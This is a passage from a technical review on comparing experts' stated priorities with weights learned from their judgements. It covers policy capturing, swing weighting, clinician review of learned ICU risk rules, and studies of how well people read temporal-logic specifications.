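Rahmani and Fu also prove that recovery is certain if the sequences exercise every part of the planted automaton and the comparisons, with their logical consequences, determine how all the sequences relate. Every sample that met these conditions led to the right automaton, as did a few that didn't. A researcher who knows the planted preference can check the conditions directly, but a real person's true automaton is unknown, so the researcher can't tell whether the sample was good enough.

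The simulated supervisor never made a mistake and answered far more questions than a person could. Comparing each of 200 sequences with half of the others takes at least 10,000 judgements, even though the preference had only four levels and no measured quantities. Karagulle and colleagues found that as few as fifty pairs could overwhelm a participant.

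## Experts' stated priorities compared with their judgements

In a recovery test, researchers know the true weights because they set them. They cannot check a real expert's weights this way, but they can ask the expert what matters most and compare the answer with how the expert judges cases. The two often disagree, perhaps because the expert has poor self-knowledge, the question was badly worded, or the expert has no fixed weights to report.

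### Policy capturing

The main method for this comparison is policy capturing. An expert rates many cases that differ in a few measured quantities, called cues, and a regression finds the cue weights that best reproduce the ratings. For example, a road-safety expert might rate drives through a crosswalk from 0 (dangerous) to 100 (safe).

| Gap margin (m) | Speed margin (m/s) | Rating |
|---|---|---|
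| 1 | 1 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 |
| 1 | 3 | 40 |
| 3 | 3 | 60 |

The regression fits these ratings exactly with 15 + 10 × gap margin + 5 × speed margin, so this expert treats 1 m of gap as worth 2 m/s of speed. Across the four drives, the gap changes the rating by 20 points and speed changes it by 10. Yet the same expert might split the points evenly if asked to divide 100 points of importance between the two cues.

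The four drives cover every combination of the cues, so the regression can separate their effects. When cues are correlated, statistical measures of a cue's importance often disagree. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues for the raw regression weight, here 10 points per metre, because it gives the expected change in the rating per unit of the cue and doesn't depend on how the cues are correlated.

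### Whether people know their own weights

*Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) reviewed the early research on judgement. Research from that period is usually taken to show that people overstate how much they use minor cues and understate how much a few major ones determine their ratings. An expert might list seven considerations even though two of them predict the expert's ratings almost completely.

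Stating weights as numbers is a hard test of self-knowledge, though. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, are usually cited for the more favourable view that people who can't state their weights accurately can still recognise their own policy among other people's. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, however, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from a set that included their colleagues'. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated themselves than the ones the researchers had derived from their decisions. A doctor's failure to recognise a set of fitted weights is therefore poor evidence on its own that the weights are wrong, since she may also fail to recognise the policy she stated herself.

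Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that every comparison of experts' stated priorities with their judgements involves two attempts to recover a model. A statistician infers the expert's policy from the judgements, and the expert describes it. A mismatch can come from an error in either attempt.

The regression usually goes wrong by assuming that people add cues together. Suppose an expert rates each of the four drives by its tighter margin, as plain STL does, and never makes a mistake. The scores are then 1, 1, 1 and 3. A regression gives both cues a weight of 0.5, and its predictions correlate with the scores at only 0.82. If we took that correlation as a measure of consistency, we would wrongly judge the expert somewhat erratic. The weights also suggest that a larger gap always raises this expert's score, which is false whenever speed is the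 tighter margin.

Stated weights match people's judgements better when people reach those judgements by adding up weighted factors. In *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making*, regression models reproduced people's judgements most accurately overall. But for people whose stated policies were essentially linear, predictions from the stated weights were highly correlated with those from regression.

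Researchers can ask experts how they combine factors as well as how much weight they give each one. In the task described in *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes*, people choose between options, then report the weights they think they used and whether they followed any of three common shortcuts. The researchers fit models of each kind to the choices and score the two reports separately. For a temporal logic model, researchers could similarly ask an expert whether a wide gap can make up for a high speed. If the expert says it can't, a weighted sum is the wrong model regardless of its weights.

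### How well weights describe a judge

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled five decades of studies in which people predicted something measurable from cues. Their data cover 259 tasks from 78 papers and almost 320,000 judgements. (*Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), the journal version, covers 249 tasks from 86 papers, so its averages may differ slightly.) Each study fits one linear model to the person's judgements and another to the true outcomes, which gives four quantities:

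| Quantity | All tasks | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: correlation between the judgements and the judge's own fitted model | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Matching: correlation between the predictions of the two models | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Predictability: correlation between the outcomes and the model fitted to them | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Leftover: correlation between what the two models fail to explain | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

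A formula called the lens model equation combines them into the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between judgements and outcomes:

accuracy = matching × predictability × consistency + leftover × √(1 − predictability²) × √(1 − consistency²)

A consistency of 0.80 means that fitted weights account for about 64% of the variation in a typical person's judgements, so the weights describe part of how that person judges. Karelaia and Hogarth estimate that replacing people with their own fitted models would raise the average accuracy from 0.55 to 0.64, because the model applies the same weights every time. They caution that a proper test needs new cases.

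Carelessness explains only part of the remaining 36%. The experts' leftover of 0.17 suggests they used valid information that the linear model lacked, either unrecorded cues or combinations of cues that a sum can't express. A weight fitted without that information may absorb part of its effect. Experts also faced less predictable tasks than novices. After adjusting for such differences, Karelaia and Hogarth found experts more consistent than novices but no better at matching the true weights.

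There are two reasons to be cautious about these averages. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier pooled analyses failed to correct for measurement error and other effects of study design. In addition, the correlations compare judgements with fitted models and outcomes, not with the weights people say they use.

### Importance depends on a range

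Even an expert who knows exactly how they judge can't say how important the gap is without knowing how much it varies. Suppose the road-safety expert judges drives at two crosswalks, using the same weights of 10 points per metre and 5 points per m/s at both. The first crosswalk is on a wide road, where cars leave gaps of 0 to 6 m. The second is on a road so narrow that no car can leave more than 1 m.

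| Crosswalk | Gap margins | Speed margins | Effect of gap | Effect of speed | Share of gap | Share of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide road | 0 to 6 m | 0 to 4 m/s | 60 points | 20 points | 75% | 25% |
| Narrow road | 0 to 1 m | 0 to 4 m/s | 10 points | 20 points | 33% | 67% |

The gap is three times as important as speed on the wide road and half as important as speed on the narrow one, although the expert trades 2 m/s for each metre of gap on both. This problem remains when everyone measures in metres and seconds, so it differs from the unit dependence of formulas.

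Swing weighting puts the range into the question. For the wide road it goes like this:

1. The expert imagines a car with the worst values in the set, with no margin on either rule.
2. The expert chooses which margin to raise first to its best value, the gap to 6 m or speed to 4 m/s. The preferred improvement, or swing, gets 100 points.
3. The expert scores the other swing against it. Someone with this expert's trade-off rate picks the gap first and gives speed about 33.
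4. The engineer divides each score by the total, which gives 75% and 25%.

Dividing each share by its range recovers the rate at which speed trades off against the gap. The gap gets 75/6 = 12.5 per metre and speed gets 25/4 = 6.25 per m/s, so one metre of gap counts as much as 2 m/s of speed. An engineer can also ask for this rate directly: "How much slower must a car go to make up for passing one metre closer?"

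A weighted minimum has no trade-off rate, so the engineer would instead have to ask which speed margin feels as tight as a gap margin of 3 m. An answer of 1 m/s implies product weights of 1 for the gap and 3 for speed. Neither an importance score nor a swing weight can replace that answer, so comparing either directly with a fitted STL weight is a mistake, whether or not the expert was right.

### How little people adjust

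When an attribute's range changes, people adjust the weight they state for it much less than the arithmetic requires. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) tested this in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* by varying the range and checking how far the weights moved. People adjusted too little under both a direct method, in which they stated ratios of importance, and a regression procedure, but the bias was smaller with the regression.

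Von Nitzsch and Weber's index of range sensitivity is 1 if people fully adjust their weights to the range and 0 if they don't adjust them at all. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) lists their results as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. It also gives values from Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995): 0.12 for direct importance ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions. Swing weighting therefore removes much of the error, but not all. According to Fischer, people take the range into account more when a question makes them compare a change in one quantity with a change in another.

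The error can reverse a decision. If the expert applies the 75% and 25% shares unchanged to the narrow road, the implied rate rises from 2 to 12 m/s per metre. Suppose one car there has margins of 1 m and 1 m/s, and a second has margins of 0 m and 4 m/s. The expert's own weights give them 15 and 20 points, so the second, slower car is safer. The unchanged shares, with each margin divided by its range, give them 0.81 and 0.25, so the first car ranks as safer.

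Analysts disagree about the remedy. According to Monat, Weber and Borcherding's review *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making* (1993) concluded that analysts should avoid methods that rely on judgements of importance. Monat thinks the scales should change instead. He argues that people have a broad idea of how much price or comfort matters and are reluctant to revise it for each new set of options. In his view, analysts should therefore let people set each scale's best and worst values from their whole experience, and then use their ordinary importance weights.

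His example is a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the analyst spreads that $200 difference over the full scale but keeps the original weights, the cheapest car wins with 7.0 out of 10, although it ranks last or joint last on everything else. With fully adjusted weights, the price weight falls to 0.179 and the most expensive car wins easily.

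*Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) supports part of Monat's case. It suggests that people judge importance with plausible ranges in mind and won't change their weights in response to changes in the options that they see as spurious. If so, a doctor who says that blood pressure matters twice as much as age is answering sensibly, but for her usual patients rather than for the dataset. The engineer needs to find out which ranges she had in mind before comparing her weights with a model's.

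### Clinicians and 126 learned rules

The fullest comparison of expert judgement with learned rules comes from intensive care. In *Expert-augmented machine learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2020) asked clinicians to judge the patients selected by each learned rule, but did not ask them for any weights.

They started with 24,508 cases from MIMIC-II, the part of the MIMIC records collected between 2001 and 2008, and 17 variables that hospitals already use in risk scores. They used RuleFit, which grows many small decision trees to predict death in hospital, turns each path through a tree into a rule, and fits an additive model with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, leaving 126 rules in this case. On held-out patients, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for patients who died and for those who survived) was 74.4%, compared with 67.3% for a random forest.

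Each rule picks out a group of patients, such as those over 75 with a systolic blood pressure below 80 and a low score for consciousness. Fifteen clinicians at the University of California San Francisco saw the typical values for each group next to those for all patients, but not the actual death rates. They rated how being in the group changes the risk of death, on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase". Rating all 126 rules took them 41 minutes on average.

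Gennatas and colleagues then ranked the rules by the clinicians' average rating and again by the actual death rate. The two rankings broadly agreed. When the rules were sorted into five groups by perceived risk, the death rate rose from each group to the next. The researchers examined the most extreme 5% of disagreements in each direction.

| Patients | Clinicians' ranking compared with the data | Explanation |
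|---|---|---|
| Elderly, with otherwise fairly normal readings | 44 and 48 places too high | Clinicians overestimated the risk of age alone |
| High blood urea nitrogen, with high bilirubin or low blood pressure | 37 places too low for two such rules | Clinicians underestimated known risk factors |
| Lowest consciousness scores, fast heart rate | 43 places too high | A coding error in the data |
| High blood oxygen ratio, fast heart rate | 39 places too low | Missing values and a hidden difference between patients |

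The coding error concerned the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. Staff can't assess responsiveness in the usual way when a patient has a breathing tube, and the database gave these patients the lowest possible score. Clinicians rightly read a low score as a sign of grave illness, but in this database it could simply mean that the patient had a breathing tube. Among patients with a score below 8, 28% of those without a tube died, compared with 19% of those with one.

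The oxygen ratio compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe, so a high value normally indicates healthy lungs. It was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. Several rules had cut-offs just above that value, such as 336.67. A rule with that cut-off excludes everyone with a filled-in value, and most patients with a measured value had a breathing tube. Above the cut-off, 13% of patients with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without. The model had learned to detect breathing tubes, which were not among its variables.

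The oxygen ratio was the most important variable for predicting both deaths and the clinicians' ratings, but for different reasons. The clinicians were responding to lung function, while the model's predictions reflected whether the patient had a breathing tube. Comparing the two lists of importance would miss this difference, because a learned weight can match an expert's priority in size and still have a different meaning.

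### Using the disagreements

Gennatas and colleagues next removed rules in order of disagreement, starting with the highest, and retrained the model on MIMIC-II. Each removal worsened predictions for other patients from the same data. They then tested the models on MIMIC-III, which contains the same patients with many values recoded, plus new patients treated between 2008 and 2012. Removing the rules with the most disagreement improved predictions for both groups, but performance fell again when only the 53 rules with the least disagreement were left.

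The restricted model also needed less data. It reached its best performance on the later records with about 400 training patients, compared with about 800 for the model with all the rules. With 6,400 training patients, it still ranked patients by risk significantly better (p = 0.001). The advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested on MIMIC-III. The clinicians' knowledge helped where the later records differed from the training data, because physiology stays the same when coding habits change.

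A gentler version keeps every rule but shrinks the weights of the disputed ones. It multiplies the penalty on a rule's weight by

1 + γ × d / (s + 4 × s_max)

Here d is the difference between the two rankings, s is the spread of the clinicians' ratings for that rule, s_max is the largest spread for any rule, and γ sets how much weight the clinicians get. The extra penalty is smaller when the clinicians disagree, but by at most 20%. A later study, *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, which predicts when children can come off a ventilator, divides d by s alone. Halving the spread then doubles the rule's disagreement score, so unanimous clinicians have far more influence.

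Ordinary cross-validation would set γ, the weight given to the clinicians' answers, to zero, because those answers don't improve predictions on data with the same errors as the training data. Gennatas and colleagues therefore call for a separate validation set, ideally from another hospital. All their patients came from one hospital, so the improvement shows that the method can withstand recoding and the passing of time, but it doesn't show that the method would work as well elsewhere.

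The number of rules can also burden the experts who review them. The early-warning system in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* began with 3,198 rules, and automatic selection still left 389 for clinicians to review. At the pace of the San Francisco clinicians, rating all 389 would take about two hours.

The ratings in the 2020 study also differ from rule weights. Clinicians judged the total risk of a group, whereas a rule's weight in an additive model is what it contributes after the other 125 rules are accounted for. A rule for a group with a high death rate can have a weight near zero if other rules already cover the same patients. Clinicians can check whether the direction of a rule's effect is plausible, but their ratings don't determine how large its weight should be.

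### Constructed or stable priorities

These comparisons assume that experts already have priorities, which they can report accurately or inaccurately. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued that people often construct their preferences while answering. His main evidence was that ways of eliciting preferences that should be equivalent give systematically different answers. He cites his 1988 work with Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic, which found that people give more weight to the more important attribute when they choose between two options than when they fill in a number to make the options equally attractive.

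An expert who ranks the gap as most important might say that 1 m of gap is worth 2 m/s, while the weights learned from the same expert's choices give 4 m/s. On the constructive view, neither number is a mistake, because the first describes how the expert trades quantities off and the second describes how the expert picks between drives. More data would make both numbers more precise but would not make them agree. The engineer would have to decide which task is more like the model's job. A planner that selects among trajectories is closer to the choice task, although an expert who has to defend a trade-off in public may prefer the stated number, which was reached by deliberation.

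Others think people do have stable values, which poor questions distort. Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron found in 1991 that weights didn't change with the range in five of six experiments, which they took as support for a "true weight" that doesn't vary with context. The weights did change in the sixth, where the scales were arbitrary and participants couldn't relate them to anything they knew. This suggests that people have settled weights for things they have experience with and improvise the rest. On this view, one of the expert's two numbers is wrong, and the engineer should look for a cause, such as a different range in mind, a missing cue, careless answers, or a model that adds up the cues when the expert doesn't.

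The range experiments fit either view, since a weight that doesn't move with the range could be a stable value or a habitual answer. A better test puts the same question to the same expert twice, some weeks apart, and also uses more than one method. von Winterfeldt, Eppel and Borcherding set up part of such a test with 200 people, who weighted the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites by four methods, including swing weighting and trade-offs. The researchers measured how far each method agreed with itself and with the others. For a risk model, with the ranges held fixed, the possible results would be as follows:

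| Same method, asked again | Different methods | What a learned weight can match |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | Same answer | One stable trade-off rate |
| Same answer | Different answers | The rate for one kind of question, reported together with that question |
| Different answer | Any result | At most a range of rates |

Asking the expert the same question twice also shows how large a mismatch has to be before it needs explaining. If the expert says 2 m/s per metre in March and 3 in April, a fitted rate of 2.5 doesn't contradict either answer, but a fitted rate of 12 would be a reason to check the ranges first.

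## Tests of whether people understand the formulas

Several of the methods above rely on people reading formulas. Doctors approve learned rules, users correct formulas that a program inferred from demonstrations, and engineers fit weighted formulas to neural driving policies so that people can inspect the policies. Researchers have rarely tested whether readers understand the formulas. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability. Of the 25 papers that claimed people could interpret the formulas, none had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

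Understanding a formula can mean at least three abilities. For always[0, 5] (gap ≥ 2 and speed ≤ 8), they are:

- Paraphrasing: the reader can say that the gap stays at least 2 m and the speed at most 8 m/s for five seconds.
- Predicting the output: given the readings from drive C, which passed within 1.5 m of the pedestrian, the reader can work out that it scores −0.5.
- Detecting a wrong rule: the reader notices that a car can satisfy the formula for five seconds and hit the pedestrian in the sixth.

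Someone can paraphrase this formula perfectly and never think of the sixth second.

### Paraphrasing and writing formulas

The most detailed evidence on paraphrasing comes from studies of linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the same operators as STL but no measured quantities. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports four rounds of studies over two years. In the first, 90 students wrote questions for each other, and the researchers chose the ones that produced the most revealing mistakes. They then tested 57 more students, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

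| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Most questions were about a panel with red, green and blue lights. Two typical misreadings were:

| Formula | Common reading | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| red until blue | Red stays on while blue is off, and blue may never come on | Blue must come on at some step, and red stays on up to then |
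| red implies (red three steps later) | Whenever red is on, it is on again three steps later | If red is on at the first step, it is on at the fourth; the formula doesn't restrict any other step |

About half of the 57 students misread "until" in this way. The crosswalk formula with "until" can be misread the same way, since it fails if the pedestrian isn't clear in time.

People who make the second mistake read an "always" into a formula that doesn't have one. When writing formulas, people more often leave out an "always" they need, which was the most common writing error in all three groups. This omission could be dangerous in a risk model. Without its "always", the formula (gap ≥ 6 or speed ≤ 3) applies only to the first moment of the drive. A car that starts 10 m from the pedestrian scores 4, even if it then passes close by at full speed. The explanation of that score would correctly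 describe the formula, but the formula would not be the rule the expert stated.

Even some specialists misuse "eventually". To say that red comes on exactly once, they wrote that eventually red is on and never comes on again. They were thinking of the first time red comes on, but the formula is also true if red flashes ten times and then stays off. An engineer who used this pattern for "the driver brakes hard at most once" would write a rule that also allows repeated hard braking.

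The error rates may understate the problem, because people can write a correct formula despite a misunderstanding. For instance, "(x until y) and eventually y" is correct but redundant, and someone who writes it may not know that "until" already guarantees y.

### Judging a single behaviour

People who use a risk model may not need to check a whole specification. They often want to know only why one drive scored badly, which should be easier because they have to consider one behaviour instead of every behaviour the formula allows.

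*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, provides some support for this. They tested two British university classes that had studied temporal logic, 24 people recruited through a research symposium, and beginners at an American university. The beginners were tested twice, first after reading a textbook and again after a lecture. The table shows the share of wrong answers, which is best compared within a column because the groups answered different sets of questions.

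| Task | Class of 2023 | Class of 2024 | Symposium | Beginners, textbook only | Beginners, after a lecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one sequence satisfies a formula | 2% | 3% | 8% | 27% | 20% |
| Explain why a formula rejects one sequence | 20% | 4% | 22% | not asked | not asked |
| Describe a formula in English | 16% | 16% | 20% | 48% | 39% |
| Write a formula | 21% | 25% | 34% | 66% | 63% |

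Judging a single sequence was the easiest or nearly the easiest task for every group. The task in the second row is the closest to explaining a bad score. Participants saw a formula and a sequence that violated it, and had to say what was wrong, such as the sequence being too short or the wrong lights being on. The class of 2023 chose from a list in which more than one answer could seem right, and Greenman and colleagues blame most of the errors on that ambiguity. The class of 2024 answered in their own words and got only 4% wrong.

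So people with some training can explain why a simple formula rejects a short sequence. Explaining a low robustness score takes more work, because the reader has to compare margins on several rules at many moments and find the margin that set the score. None of these studies included robustness scores. To test this, an engineer could simply show people the readings from several drives like C and ask which rule set each score, when, and by how much.

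People who do well on such a test could still miss faults in the rules. They usually ask for an explanation when a drive scores badly, but a rule that is too lenient gives dangerous drives good scores. They would probably not investigate the drive in which the car hits the pedestrian in the sixth second, because its score is positive.

### Detecting a wrong rule

Siu and colleagues tested this harder ability with STL. They recruited 62 adults, most from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods, a field that uses mathematics to specify and check systems. Participants first learned the notation and the rules of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, with practice questions and feedback. To win, the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the stationary red players.

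Each participant then judged 30 specifications, drawn at random from 60. A specification was valid only if every plan that satisfied it won the game. Participants chose among three answers: the specification was valid, no plan could satisfy it, or some plan that satisfied it would lose.

The participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would average 33%, but answering "valid" every time would average 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. If all participants had been equally able, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 9 points over 30 questions, so some participants were much better at the task than others.

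Participants approved specifications much more often than they rejected them, both when the specification was valid and when it allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Someone reading the crosswalk formula could similarly approve it after picturing one careful driver who satisfies it.

This bias makes an expert's approval of a learned rule weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose half of a model's rules are wrong, and a reviewer approves 80% of the correct rules and 60% of the wrong ones. About 43% of the approved rules would be wrong. The clinicians who rated the San Francisco risk rules had a better task in this respect. They estimated each group's risk without seeing the true death rate, so they had no answer to approve.

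Siu and colleagues presented the specifications in three formats:

- a formula in the usual symbols;
- English text, with each condition on its own line and nested conditions indented;
- a decision tree with the conditions at its branches.

Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format didn't significantly affect their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the only difficulty. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder, although all of them were short compared with the rules a real vehicle would need.

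Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher. The rank correlation was 0.28, so familiarity accounts for about 8% of the variation in ranks. Education was a significant factor in the main analysis, but its own correlation with the score was not significant (p = 0.079). The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were highly confident, and just as confident when wrong as when right. An engineer therefore can't rely on a specialist's confidence to tell whether a formula is right.

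Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the LTL data from 2022 and found signs of the same bias in judgements of single sequences. Correct answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every case except one group's judgements of sequences that violated the formula.

### Making people look for examples

If people approve a rule because they imagine only one good outcome, making them construct examples might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a follow-up from the same laboratory. Their 55 participants judged ten specifications for a similar game, in which an agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to an opponent. The specifications used words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols, and participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

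Two of the three groups had to draw paths that satisfied the specification before they answered. An answer of "valid" required three winning paths, and "invalid" required one losing path. For one of these groups, the software rejected any path that broke the specification. The table leaves out people who gave up.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged without drawing paths | 62% | 20 minutes |
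| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups beat the 50% expected from guessing, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. The groups had only about 15 people each, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Drawing paths with feedback took twice as long, and the results are consistent with either a 10-point gain from it or no gain.

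On average, people answered 65% of the questions correctly. If they tossed a coin whenever they didn't know the answer, they would have known it for only 30% of the questions. Whether a specification was valid made no significant difference this time, so the bias towards approval may depend on how researchers set up the task.

The paths people drew help explain their errors. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification. But for invalid specifications, paths that satisfied the specification accompanied wrong answers more often than right ones. People could follow the constraints, draw three winning paths and approve the rule without finding the path that loses. Others correctly rejected an invalid specification but drew a path it didn't allow, which isn't a valid counterexample.

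One participant described a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Someone using this strategy asks whether a malicious driver could satisfy the rule, instead of whether a good driver would. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, and testing lawyers and forensic accountants, who look for loopholes professionally.

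### Training and tools

Training appears to help people read formulas more than it helps them check rules. The British classes in the LTL study made few errors on single sequences, while the participants who knew formal methods did only slightly better at finding wrong rules. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that adapts its exercises to the learner's mistakes. This could correct specific misreadings, such as the one of "until", but a person who knows exactly what "until" means can still overlook a missing rule.

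Hurley and colleagues cite experiments by Rick Vinter and others in which people reading natural-language specifications relied on everyday reasoning instead of following the logic. A language model that translates formulas into fluent English could therefore make them easier to read without making errors easier to find.

Other tools show what a formula allows. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* describes STL Debugger, a program that plots a formula's meaning and generates examples, so that users can see where the formula differs from what they intended and revise it. The team found it useful for writing their own formulas, even though they already knew logic. This is encouraging, but they also knew what they wanted the formulas to mean and how the tool worked.

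Robustness could help to choose the examples. Hurley and colleagues propose showing people a varied set of behaviours that only just satisfy the formula. At the crosswalk, one example might be a car that is 2.1 m from the pedestrian after five seconds and still approaching at 7.9 m/s. It scores 0.1, and a viewer would ask what happens next. But this method would miss some faults. A car that parks 20 m away and never reaches the crosswalk shows that the formula doesn't require the car to reach any destination, but it scores 8, so it would not be among the examples.

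As another remedy, Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that approving one means rejecting the others.

### Weighted formulas

None of these user studies tested weighted formulas, so they provide no direct evidence that people can interpret a learned weight. Weights probably make all three abilities harder to exercise. For example, a reader can paraphrase "speed has a weight of 2 and the gap has a weight of 1" and still predict the wrong ranking.

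Under the plain product definition, for example, those weights rank drive A above drive B. Someone who thinks the larger weight means speed matters most would pick B, the slower drive. So would someone who ignores the weights, because B has the higher unweighted score. Asking people to choose between the drives would therefore show whether they can predict the weights' effect.

The choice of baseline matters as much here as in the capture-the-flag experiment. If the weights change the ranking in only 20% of the pairs, a person who ignores the weights will get 80% right. A useful test would mainly use pairs in which the weights reverse the ranking.

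An engineer could test whether experts can detect a wrong weight by showing them two versions of a model, one with the weights fitted to their choices and the other with the gap and speed weights swapped. Each expert would see how both versions rank a few drives, then pick the one that better matches their view. If experts picked the swapped version about half the time, their approval of the fitted weights would be weak evidence that those weights reflect their priorities.
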